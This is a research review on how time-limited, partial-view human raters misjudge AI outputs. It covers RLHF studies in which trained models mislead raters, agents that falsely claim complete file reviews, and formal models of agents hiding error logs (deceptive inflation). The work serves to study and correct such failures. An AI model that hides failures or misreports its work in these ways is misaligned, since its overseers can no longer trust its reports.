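There is a reasonable case for giving raters separate buttons for different reasons not to choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish a person who doesn't care which option wins from one who has strong reasons on both sides. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports that researchers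 still debate the effects of a "no preference" option in listening tests, though it tends to make results more precise. That study also measured whether listeners could hear any difference between the recordings, which helps show whether "no preference" means they heard none.

A "cannot tell" button would mostly catch the gaps that raters can see. The project often knows what else it has left out, and could add a notice such as "two sources not shown" to a random half of the comparisons. If raters used the button more when they saw the notice, they had been failing to notice the missing information without it. If they only became less confident but made the same choices, they would need to see the actual sources.

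## Rating AI answers with too little time or evidence

The findings on gratings, faces and laptops apply to AI-written text and code only if people rating that text and code also have noisy impressions of quality, guess at the parts they don't check, and make similar guesses to one another.

Noise is easy to find in ratings of chatbot answers. When Broukhim and colleagues split their readers into halves, the halves chose the same answer barely more often than chance. But noise in reading differs from noise in vision. Every word of a flawed proof is legible, and a hurried reader either catches the bad step or misses it. Missing it can turn a confident "wrong" into a confident "right", so a bell curve around the true quality describes judgments of proofs and programs less well than judgments of gratings, the striped patterns used in vision experiments.

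Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that raters guess about what they haven't checked, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired ten students with Python experience to decide whether AI-written programs were correct. In a pilot study, the students often relied on tests, which run a program on one input and check the result. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. They then judged the whole program largely from those few results, although they could have checked more.

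The students also made similar mistakes. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the truth (0.49). If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students would have been only 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so more than half of their agreement came from something other than the right answer. The easy tests are a likely source of this extra agreement. A student's verdict correlated almost as strongly with whether the program passed the two simplest official tests (0.59) as with another student's verdict. Ten students is a small sample, but all three assumptions look reasonable, at least for code.

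Raters' mistakes could also be more serious with AI outputs than with gratings, because developers train AI systems to win raters' approval, whereas observers' judgments don't change a grating. The faults that remain after training may be the ones that raters tend to miss.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than most people can read in three minutes.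 In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

Each task used 250 questions. The researchers assigned the questions to raters at random and did not tell them which version of the model had produced each output. In the table, the error rate is how often raters' verdicts were wrong, and the false-positive rate is how often they accepted a wrong output as correct. The researchers calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong.

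| Task and source of the training reward | Approval | Error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more often than chance. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model, so the results don't depend on a few gullible people. Raters also tried at least as hard on the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

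Those tests often missed the problem. One of the trained model's programs passed all four tests that a rater wrote, so the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, while the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes switched sides halfway through.

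Raters also stated how confident they were that an output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. After the model's training, readers accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while programmers mostly accepted more wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard. Discarding low-confidence labels would therefore have left many of the readers' new mistakes in the data.

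The payments make the programmers' confidence hard to interpret. A verdict at 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, compared with $4 and $2 at 75%. Claiming 100% confidence therefore paid more on average for anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Students who chose 75% gave up money, which suggests real doubt, but the confidence ratings can't be read as probabilities.

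### Worse judgment or easier approval

A rise in false positives could mean that raters became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (lower sensitivity) or that they became readier to say "correct" (a lower criterion). The earlier formulas for d′ and c combine to give

−z(F) = d′/2 + c

where F is now the false-positive rate. In the programming task, F rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so the right-hand side fell by about 0.48. A drop of 0.48 in c would produce this, and so would a drop of 0.97 in d′. The two explanations make opposite predictions about correct programs. Raters with a lower criterion would accept more of them, while raters with lower sensitivity and the same criterion would accept fewer.

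The changes in approval and error rates give a rough estimate of how many additional approvals went to wrong answers. An additional approval adds an error if the output is wrong and removes one if it is right. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs if correctness stayed the same. By the same arithmetic, wrong answers received 8.4 of the 9.4 additional points of approval in the reading task with Arena votes. In the other reading setting, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8. If raters had only lowered their criterion, they would have approved more right answers too, so their sensitivity must have fallen.

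Raters are unlikely to have used a different threshold for each version, since they didn't know which one they were judging. A simpler explanation is that their threshold stayed the same and training made wrong outputs look better. If the curve for wrong programs moves toward the curve for right ones, false positives rise and approvals of right programs stay the same, as happened here. The calculated c also falls, by about 0.24, even though raters are no more lenient. Similarly, c changed for the blurred guns, but the threshold may not have.

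The experiment shows how raters with limited time judge a trained model's outputs, but not how much the time limit affects their judgments, because every rater had the same three or ten minutes. Measuring that effect would require giving some raters three minutes and others an hour to judge the same outputs. Lack of time probably caused many of the errors, since readers were wrong about 41–43% of the time even before training, on questions that other people had settled without a time limit. But those people answered the questions themselves rather than judging an AI's argument, so they aren't a proper comparison group.

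Some of the training signal came from sources other than hurried raters. The first reading setting used judgments from people with no time limit, and the programming setting used automatic tests that imitated raters' checks.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The strongest criticism of the experiment is that the AI systems lacked text they needed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems in the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them. The model in training received only the beginning of each story. When the critics asked GPT-4o to assess the shortened stories, it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the questions.

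A model that can't find the right answer can still learn to argue well. When the critics reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

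The missing text may not explain the whole difference. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only the setting with Arena votes and did not repeat the human ratings. The original paper's lead author told them that human judges in an earlier project hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction.

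This criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. People who had the whole passage and three minutes to use it accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model trained on fragments. The criticism also applies less to the programming result, since the length limit cut off only about 30% of the problems. However, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which could be one reason raters found the trained model's programs hard to follow.

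In a control experiment in the original paper, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and raters judged the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than in the main experiment. A faulty reward seems to have caused most of the harm, but the result is consistent with the fault coming from either human weaknesses or the missing story.

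No one seems to have repeated the human ratings with more time or evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a test about marketplaces. These findings are related, but they don't measure how often raters mistook wrong answers for right ones.

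### Citations that few people check

Readers who doubt an AI answer can often check its sources, but seldom do. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated the answers for trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got links relevant to the answer, and the rest got links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

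People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, but they trusted relevant links more than random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Even that figure overstates their effort, because it counts hovering over a link to see its address as a check. Those who checked reported less trust, but the researchers did not assign people to check, so doubt may have led to checking rather than the other way around.

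This is good evidence that the mere presence of a citation can raise an answer's ratings, because participants were randomly assigned to the answers they saw. It is less direct evidence about preference labels, since each participant rated one answer at a time. The votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected do compare answers. In that data, irrelevant citations were associated with more votes, but citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters who read the sources should have marked those answers down, so the result may mean that voters did not read them. However, an AI system decided which citations were contradictory, and the sample was small.

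The same project compared models with and without web search on two sites and showed citations on only one. On Arena's general chat site, where the researchers turned citations off, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search won 143 votes against the same model without search and lost 156, with 245 ties. On the search site, where citations were visible, other search models won 126 votes against Gemini 2.5 Pro without search and lost 90, with 99 ties. Visible citations may have helped the search models, but the questions, the competing models and the users' expectations also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the citations' effect.

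Hou and colleagues found that researchers who could open the cited sources favored answers with fewer and more varied citations. A second dataset of 169 comparisons by 31 PhD-level annotators showed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 6.5 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in their variety raised it by 11.7 points.

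These annotators also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A reader can spot a mismatch without opening the sources, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked whether the sources supported the claims. Access to the sources wasn't randomized in either dataset, so the effect of access remains unknown.

For its AI judges, the study altered the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each pair and left the answer's text unchanged. Shuffling the words in titles or changing publication years made the four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Moving the web addresses to the wrong references, so that every link led to the wrong page, lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the links, and they reacted mainly to surface faults.

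### When doctors prefer an answer that is no safer

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians chose between answers from 13 AI models without knowing which model wrote them. Clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures.

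The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models answered different mixes of cases, so some of this gap may reflect harder questions. Across the 12 models in the results table, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, which is practically none. A chart in the paper shows −0.61, but the table's figures don't yield that value.

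Comparing two answers to the same case keeps differences between cases from affecting the result. In 5,162 such comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less harmless 4.0% of the time, and one they had scored as no more harmless 46.0% of the time. The second figure includes the first, so the two answers had equal scores in about 42% of comparisons, and clinicians must have chosen between them on some other basis. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 of every 58 comparisons) and the more accurate answer 97% of the time, a much milder conflict between choices and scores than the paper's title suggests.

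Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The two groups of features scored 0.588 and 0.551 on a scale of fit from 0 to 1. All the features together scored only 0.731, so the two groups mostly explain the same choices. The overlap makes sense because an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. Treating completeness as a surface feature is therefore misleading.

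The more serious limitation is that the same clinician supplied both the preference and the safety scores. A clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose may prefer the answer and also score it as harmless, and the two judgments will agree. The study can therefore detect dangers that clinicians noticed but considered less important than other qualities, but not dangers they missed.

Differences between short and long answers hint that time or attention may matter. The models that clinicians preferred also tended to have higher accuracy scores when answers were shorter (a correlation of 0.62), but not when they were longer (0.01). Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, yet about half of the longer ones received failing scores for harmlessness, compared with 23% of the shorter ones. A lack of time to read long answers closely could explain this pattern. But answer length wasn't randomly assigned,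 harder cases may have led to longer answers, and a correlation across a dozen or so models is unstable.

### Judging a long task by its final report

An AI agent may open dozens of files and run many commands before it writes a short report. Someone who rates only the report has to trust its description of the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often that trust would be misplaced. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared the final reports with logs of what the agents had read.

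In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one of the files untouched, even though reading one line unique to a file counted as touching it. An AI judge classified 409 of the 774 reports as falsely claiming a full review, 213 as not mentioning the gap and 152 as admitting it. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file.

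No people rated these reports, but the counts limit how much a rater should believe them. Even if all 366 complete runs had claimed a full review, that claim would have been true in only 47% of the 775 cases. Like the readers who saw half the arguments about a school, a rater who sees only the report has little reason to suspect that anything is missing. Such a rater will probably prefer a report that falsely claims complete coverage to one that admits the agent skipped ten files.

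*trajectory-judge* (2026) used a design that would be valuable for studying human raters. It kept an agent's run fixed and varied how much of the run an AI judge could see. It also paired each run containing a planted fault with the clean run it came from. In one pair, the fault did not change the agent's final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged both runs, while a judge that checked each step flagged only the faulty one. Counting only correctly flagged faults would have credited the first judge with detecting a fault it couldn't see.

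Seeing the steps helped much less when the fault was in the reply itself. For replies that contained an invented promise, judges' score for distinguishing the faulty run from the clean one was 0.18 when they were told to check each step and 0.16 when they saw only the reply. *AgentHorizon* (2026) also found that judges can make mistakes even with a full record. Its AI judges received screenshots and logs of long computer tasks, but were worst at identifying runs with a harmful side effect. They could confirm that the agent had produced what the user asked for and still overlook an action that made the run unacceptable.

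The nearest evidence on human raters comes from a website where users compare complete data analyses by AI agents. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on analyses of their own data. The reports averaged 13 pages, and each analysis also included the agent's code, files and log. Users most often said they chose an analysis because it was more complete (61% of votes with a stated reason) or more accurate (48%). A one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, after the researchers accounted for the competing models and other features of the analyses.

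Figures can make an analysis easier to understand, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. But when three AI judges re-examined 500 of the comparisons, they agreed on 37 in which the report with better figures was less correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these, while the AI judges did so in 68–78%.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI judges decided which report was more correct, so their choices were likely to match that standard. With only 37 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for users runs from about 26% to 56%, which is compatible with no overall preference for either kind of report. Sun and colleagues also gave every user the same access to the complete analyses, so we can't tell from the votes whether users would have chosen differently with only the reports, or whether the code and logs helped them.

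## What a system trained on partial-view labels learns

Users who see only an agent's final report have to guess what the agent did, so their labels reflect that guess as well as the work. Lang and colleagues modeled mathematically what a system learns from such labels. They prove that even with unlimited labels, standard training can lead a system to hide its failures or waste effort proving its successes.

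### How a rater's guess becomes the goal

In the model, a history, s, is everything that happens while an agent does a task, including whatever it does out of sight. Its true value, G(s), is the sum of the rewards for the states the agent passes through. The rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log file, and several histories can produce the same log.

From the log, the rater forms a belief, B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each history that might lie behind it. The log's value to the rater is the average true value of those histories, weighted by their probabilities:

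V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

If the rater thinks a log is equally likely to come from a history worth 10 and one worth −4, V is 3. The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with V in place of true quality:

P(o₁ over o₂) = σ(β[V(o₁) − V(o₂)])

Standard training assumes that the rater saw the history itself, so when it fits values to the labels, it gives each history the value of the log that history produced. Lang and colleagues call this value G_obs(s). Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs, which they call J_obs. They call the average true value J. The system therefore maximizes how good its behavior looks to the rater, even though the training procedure has worked as designed. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on labels without a separate reward model,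 has the same problem.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a history in either direction. The overestimation error, E⁺, is how much better the history looks than it is, and the underestimation error, E⁻, is how much worse it looks:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behavior, both relative to the policy with the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is larger than the best policy's and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is smaller than the best policy's and its true value is lower. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan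 the next steps.

The main theorem assumes that a given history always produces the same observation, so it applies better to a log with a missing line than to a video with random grain. It also assumes that the rater follows the formula above, and that training has unlimited labels and finds the policy that looks best. If the trained policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

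The proof is short. For any history, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over everything a policy might do gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, so either average overestimation is higher or average underestimation is lower. The theorem classifies failures, but we can't use it to predict how common or severe they will be.

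The word "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that an agent can learn such behavior by trial and error, without any model of what the rater believes.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns 10 more, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If the attempt then fails, the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. The rater dislikes hidden errors, so hiding one subtracts a further r points.

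Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning how likely the rater thinks it is that a blank conceals a failed attempt. A visible failure lowers the agent's rating by 5 points. A blank lowers it by h(5 + r) on average, so hiding errors looks better than showing them when

h < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, hiding errors benefits the agent unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a blank conceals a failure. If r is 5, the threshold is 50%. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discards errors.

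The chance of success does affect what the agent should do. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare three policies when r is 1, all of which begin by installing the drivers. Apparent value means J_obs.

| Chance of success | Policy | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
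| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation has an even chance of success, the agent should try it and show any errors. If the rater is 50% suspicious, hiding errors looks best, and the rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation. At 90% suspicion, training produces the right policy. The agent then never leaves a blank, so the rater never finds out whether the suspicion was reasonable.

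More suspicion from raters doesn't always help. When the next installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. At 90% suspicion, stopping looks so bad that the agent attempts the installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is overjustification. At 50% suspicion, it attempts the installation and hides the errors. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

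### A log that is silent about success

In the opposite example, the log can hide a success. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful NumPy install adds 5 points and a failed one subtracts 1. By default, the log reports only failures, so if it shows none, either NumPy installed correctly or the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also request a verbose log, which confirms a success, but this version of the example subtracts a point for it because the rater doesn't want to read it.

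With an even chance of success, installing NumPy with default logging adds 2 points on average, installing it with the verbose log adds 1.5, and stopping after Python adds nothing. But the rater values silence in the log at 5 points times their trust that it means success. With 90% trust, stopping appears to add 4.5 points, so the agent learns not to try installing NumPy. With 10% trust, stopping appears to add 0.5, so the agent learns to install it with the verbose log. The switch happens at 30% trust, where both options appear to add 1.5 points.

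Default logging is the best policy, but it never looks best to the rater. An agent that uses it risks a visible error, and if it succeeds, the rater sees no output, just as if the agent had stopped.

At 90% trust, stopping after Python meets both of the paper's definitions. The rater overestimates it by 4.5 points, which is deceptive inflation. It is also overjustification, because the rater would have underestimated the default installation by 0.25 points, and stopping removes that error but lowers the true value. The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the name suggests, since it applies here even though the agent has not justified anything to anyone.

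Lang and colleagues also ran standard training in simulation while varying the penalties and the rater's beliefs. In the CUDA example, behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted. The same was true in the NumPy example except in four cases, where the agent used the verbose log when it should have stopped.

### What developers could recover by knowing the rater's beliefs

Part of the problem is that standard training uses the wrong model of the rater. If developers knew B, they could search for values of G that predict the labels given the rater's beliefs, which we can call belief-aware training. In the simplest case, from Emmons, a faulty screen swaps red and blue, so a rater who prefers red keeps choosing things that are really blue. A developer who knows about the swap can reverse it and learn the rater's real preference, even though every label is wrong.

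This works because red and blue still look different. It can fail when different outcomes look the same. Suppose a rater tests AI-written programs and can see only whether they run. The rater thinks that half of the programs that run have a hidden flaw. The belief matrix B has one row for each thing the rater might see and one column for each thing that might have happened:

| Rater sees | Sound program | Hidden flaw | Crash |
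|---|---|---|---|
| It runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the true values are 10 for a sound program, −6 for a flawed one and 0 for a crash, the rater values a program that runs at 2, the average of 10 and −6, and a crash at 0. Swapping the values of sound and flawed programs would produce the same labels, but a system that learned the swapped values would prefer flawed programs. More generally, shifting the two values by equal amounts in opposite directions never changes a label.

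Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable changes the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change in values that averages to zero for everything the rater might see. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains the changes that could come from adding up rewards for individual states. Only changes in both sets are a problem. If the only such change is zero, unlimited labels determine the true values up to a constant, and that constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

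### Noise and merged outcomes

Noise that makes outcomes harder to tell apart doesn't necessarily create any ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, outcome a is worth −1 and outcome b is worth 2. Each looks like itself two-thirds of the time and like the other one-third of the time. A rater who knows this, and thinks the two outcomes equally common, has the beliefs

| Rater sees | Outcome a | Outcome b |
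|---|---|---|
| Looks like a | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Looks like b | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Something that looks like a is then worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0 to the rater, and something that looks like b is worth 1. Developers can learn this difference of 1 from the labels. They know that the rater's uncertainty shrinks differences to a third of their true size, so they can work out that the true difference is 3.

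Lang and colleagues prove a more general version. It requires as many possible observations as histories, and the matrix of probabilities linking them must be invertible. The rater must also update beliefs by Bayes' rule and give every history a nonzero probability. Developers can then recover the values from unlimited labels even if they don't know which noisy version the rater saw, as long as they know the probabilities. Repeated labels on one noisy copy would not be enough, because the method depends on the noise varying.

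Recovery can still require many more labels. In this example, multiplying the estimated difference by 3 also multiplies its sampling error by 3, so developers would need roughly nine times as many labels for the same precision. If the partial view showed each outcome correctly only 51% of the time, the multiplier would be 50 and developers would need about 2,500 times as many labels.

Some kinds of randomness in what the rater sees also prevent us from recovering values from the rater's choices. Suppose three outcomes are equally common, and the third produces each possible appearance with a probability halfway between those of the first two. Raising the values of the first two by half a point and lowering the value of the third by a point would not change the rater's choices, even though anyone could tell the three outcomes apart with enough looks.

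Conversely, developers can sometimes separate outcomes that look identical. In the NumPy example, they can compare failing with doing nothing by using logs in which the agent did either before installing Python. Adding logs of failures after Python lets them find the value of stopping there. The rest of the rating for silence must then come from successful installations. At 90% trust, silence is worth 4.5 points more than stopping, so a silent success must be worth 4.5/0.9, or 5.

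The CUDA example has no such route, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The labels therefore give only an average value for the two cases. A hidden failure also looks the same as not trying, both before and after the agent installs the drivers.

### Tests with simulated raters

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training on both examples with a simulated rater who followed their formula exactly. The training data contained the exact probability of each choice, so there was no sampling error. They repeated each test ten times and got the same policy every time.

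| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard training | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% suspicion | Show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% trust | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% trust | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

Standard training failed all four tests, and belief-aware training passed three. Belief-aware training's one failure came from the ambiguity in the CUDA example. A successful installation is worth 11 points in total, with or without the instruction to discard errors. But if the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 11.6 with the instruction and 10.4 without it fit the labels as well as the true values do. With those values, hiding errors scores 3.3 on average and showing them scores 3.2,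 so a small mistake in the learned values, which no label could correct, is enough to make the agent hide errors.

The other CUDA test had the same weakness, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. The true values were 1 point for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure, but −2.6 and −4.6 would have fitted the labels equally well, and with those values the agent would have attempted the hopeless installation. The theory guaranteed success in only the two NumPy tests, so succeeding in three of the four tests makes the method look more reliable than it is.

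Belief-aware training can do worse than standard training. Suppose two outcomes look the same and are equally good, while a third looks different and is better. A system with standard training correctly chooses the third. A belief-aware system could assign a very high value to one of the identical-looking outcomes and a very low value to the other, and then choose the overvalued one. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for methods that make a system act cautiously when several sets of values fit the labels.

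Developers will also never know B exactly. If there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values, but how small they need to be depends on the case. Suppose the rater in the NumPy example has 90% trust and developers assume 80%. They will value a silent success at 5.6 points instead of 5 and still get the right policy. If the rater has 10% trust and developers assume 20%, they will value it at 2.5 points. A success with the verbose log is worth 4, so the agent will wrongly use the verbose log.

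### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré think it more realistic to assume that raters judge a few features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball, than that they read a log and assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. In their model, each feature's strength is multiplied by how much the rater likes or dislikes it, and the sum of these products is the sequence's true value. The rater's feedback is based on the same likes and dislikes, but uses the strengths the rater believes the features have. The model therefore also covers raters who see everything but lack the skill to judge it.

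Suppose a rater gives a software update 1 point for every bug it fixes and takes off 2 for every bug it adds. Developers know what the rater believed about three updates, but not these two numbers:

| Update | Bugs the rater thinks it fixed | Bugs the rater thinks it added | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Updates A and B are not enough to recover the numbers, because the rater believes that both contain four fixes for every new bug. Half a point per fix and no penalty for new bugs would also explain both ratings. Adding update C leaves only one solution, which is 1 point per fix and −2 per new bug. The calculation would still work even if the rater were wrong about the bugs in all three updates.

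Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity. For this, it is enough that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes in at some point. A rater who always imagines the same ratio of fixes to new bugs doesn't meet this condition, however many updates they rate.

Since developers can't write down a person's exact features, Lang and Forré propose a weaker requirement called covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent every pair of true values and ratings that the other allows. If the covering model is also complete, developers can use it in place of the rater's. Covering holds when some linear translation from the model's features to the rater's agrees with the rater's beliefs about each observation. A model with many features is more likely to cover the rater's, but it needs more varied beliefs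 to be complete.

The paper suggests building such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The idea draws on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to translate a language model's internal activity linearly into features people can understand. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it on a real system.

The hardest requirement may be knowing the true features. In the example above, developers can use the recovered numbers to score a new update only if they can find out how many bugs it really adds. For work that people can't check, a foundation model would have to represent that fact accurately, and developers would have to be able to find it in the model. A belief model can help developers interpret mistaken feedback, but they still need another source of information about what the AI did.

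### How realistic are the assumptions?

Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Real people don't do so exactly, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic, since real feedback is likely to be at least as misleading. They also describe a task in which an agent picks one of three actions, a, b or c, and no pattern of choices by the rater would lead training to favor c, even when c is the best action. Actions b and c normally look the same, but c occasionally has the same result as a. If the rater prefers the look of b and c, training favors b, which produces it every time. If the rater prefers the look of a, training favors a.

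That reply holds for the results about how training fails, but not for those about recovering values. Belief-aware training uses exactly how often a rater chooses one option to infer how strongly they prefer it. If the formula linking the two is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong even when developers know B perfectly.

The model also assumes a single rater whose values and mood don't change. Lang and colleagues justify the fixed values by noting that raters may follow written guidelines. But guidelines may not keep standards constant, and Chen and colleagues found that the same Arena voters became harsher over time. If a rater's standards or suspicions shift during a project, one fixed B won't describe all of their labels.

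Raters can't reliably avoid the problem by holding accurate beliefs about the agent. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy's apparent and true values are equal if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. For instance, a rater who knew that an agent hid every error would treat a blank as a certain failure. But raters label outputs before training is finished, and the agent then changes in response. Filan points out that a rater who expects deception may get an agent that overjustifies, while a rater who expects honesty may get one that deceives, so both turn out to be wrong. Emmons adds that even a perfectly calibrated rater can't give useful feedback about what happens in a room with no camera.

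Filan also questions the comparison with the best policy. That policy might teach the rater a great deal, so an ordinary policy could count as deceptive just for teaching less. Emmons says the authors considered allowing other comparisons but worried that a badly chosen one would distort the definition. He doubts that the theorem would hold for an arbitrary comparison. However, the paper's proof works for any policy that is truly better than the trained one but looks worse, so developers could compare a trained system with an earlier version that meets those conditions.

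Overjustification may also be worth accepting. Filan says he would like an AI system to make an effort to keep him informed, and Emmons agrees that overjustification is more a trade-off between getting work done and knowing what happened than a new danger. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, the needless attempt loses 3.5 points compared with stopping. Hiding errors loses 4.4 points and also misinforms the rater.

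### Follow-up work

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors favor it over the better policy by at least the true gap between them. In the CUDA example with an even chance of success and 50% suspicion, hiding errors is worse by 0.5 points, and the rater's error favors it by 1.5.

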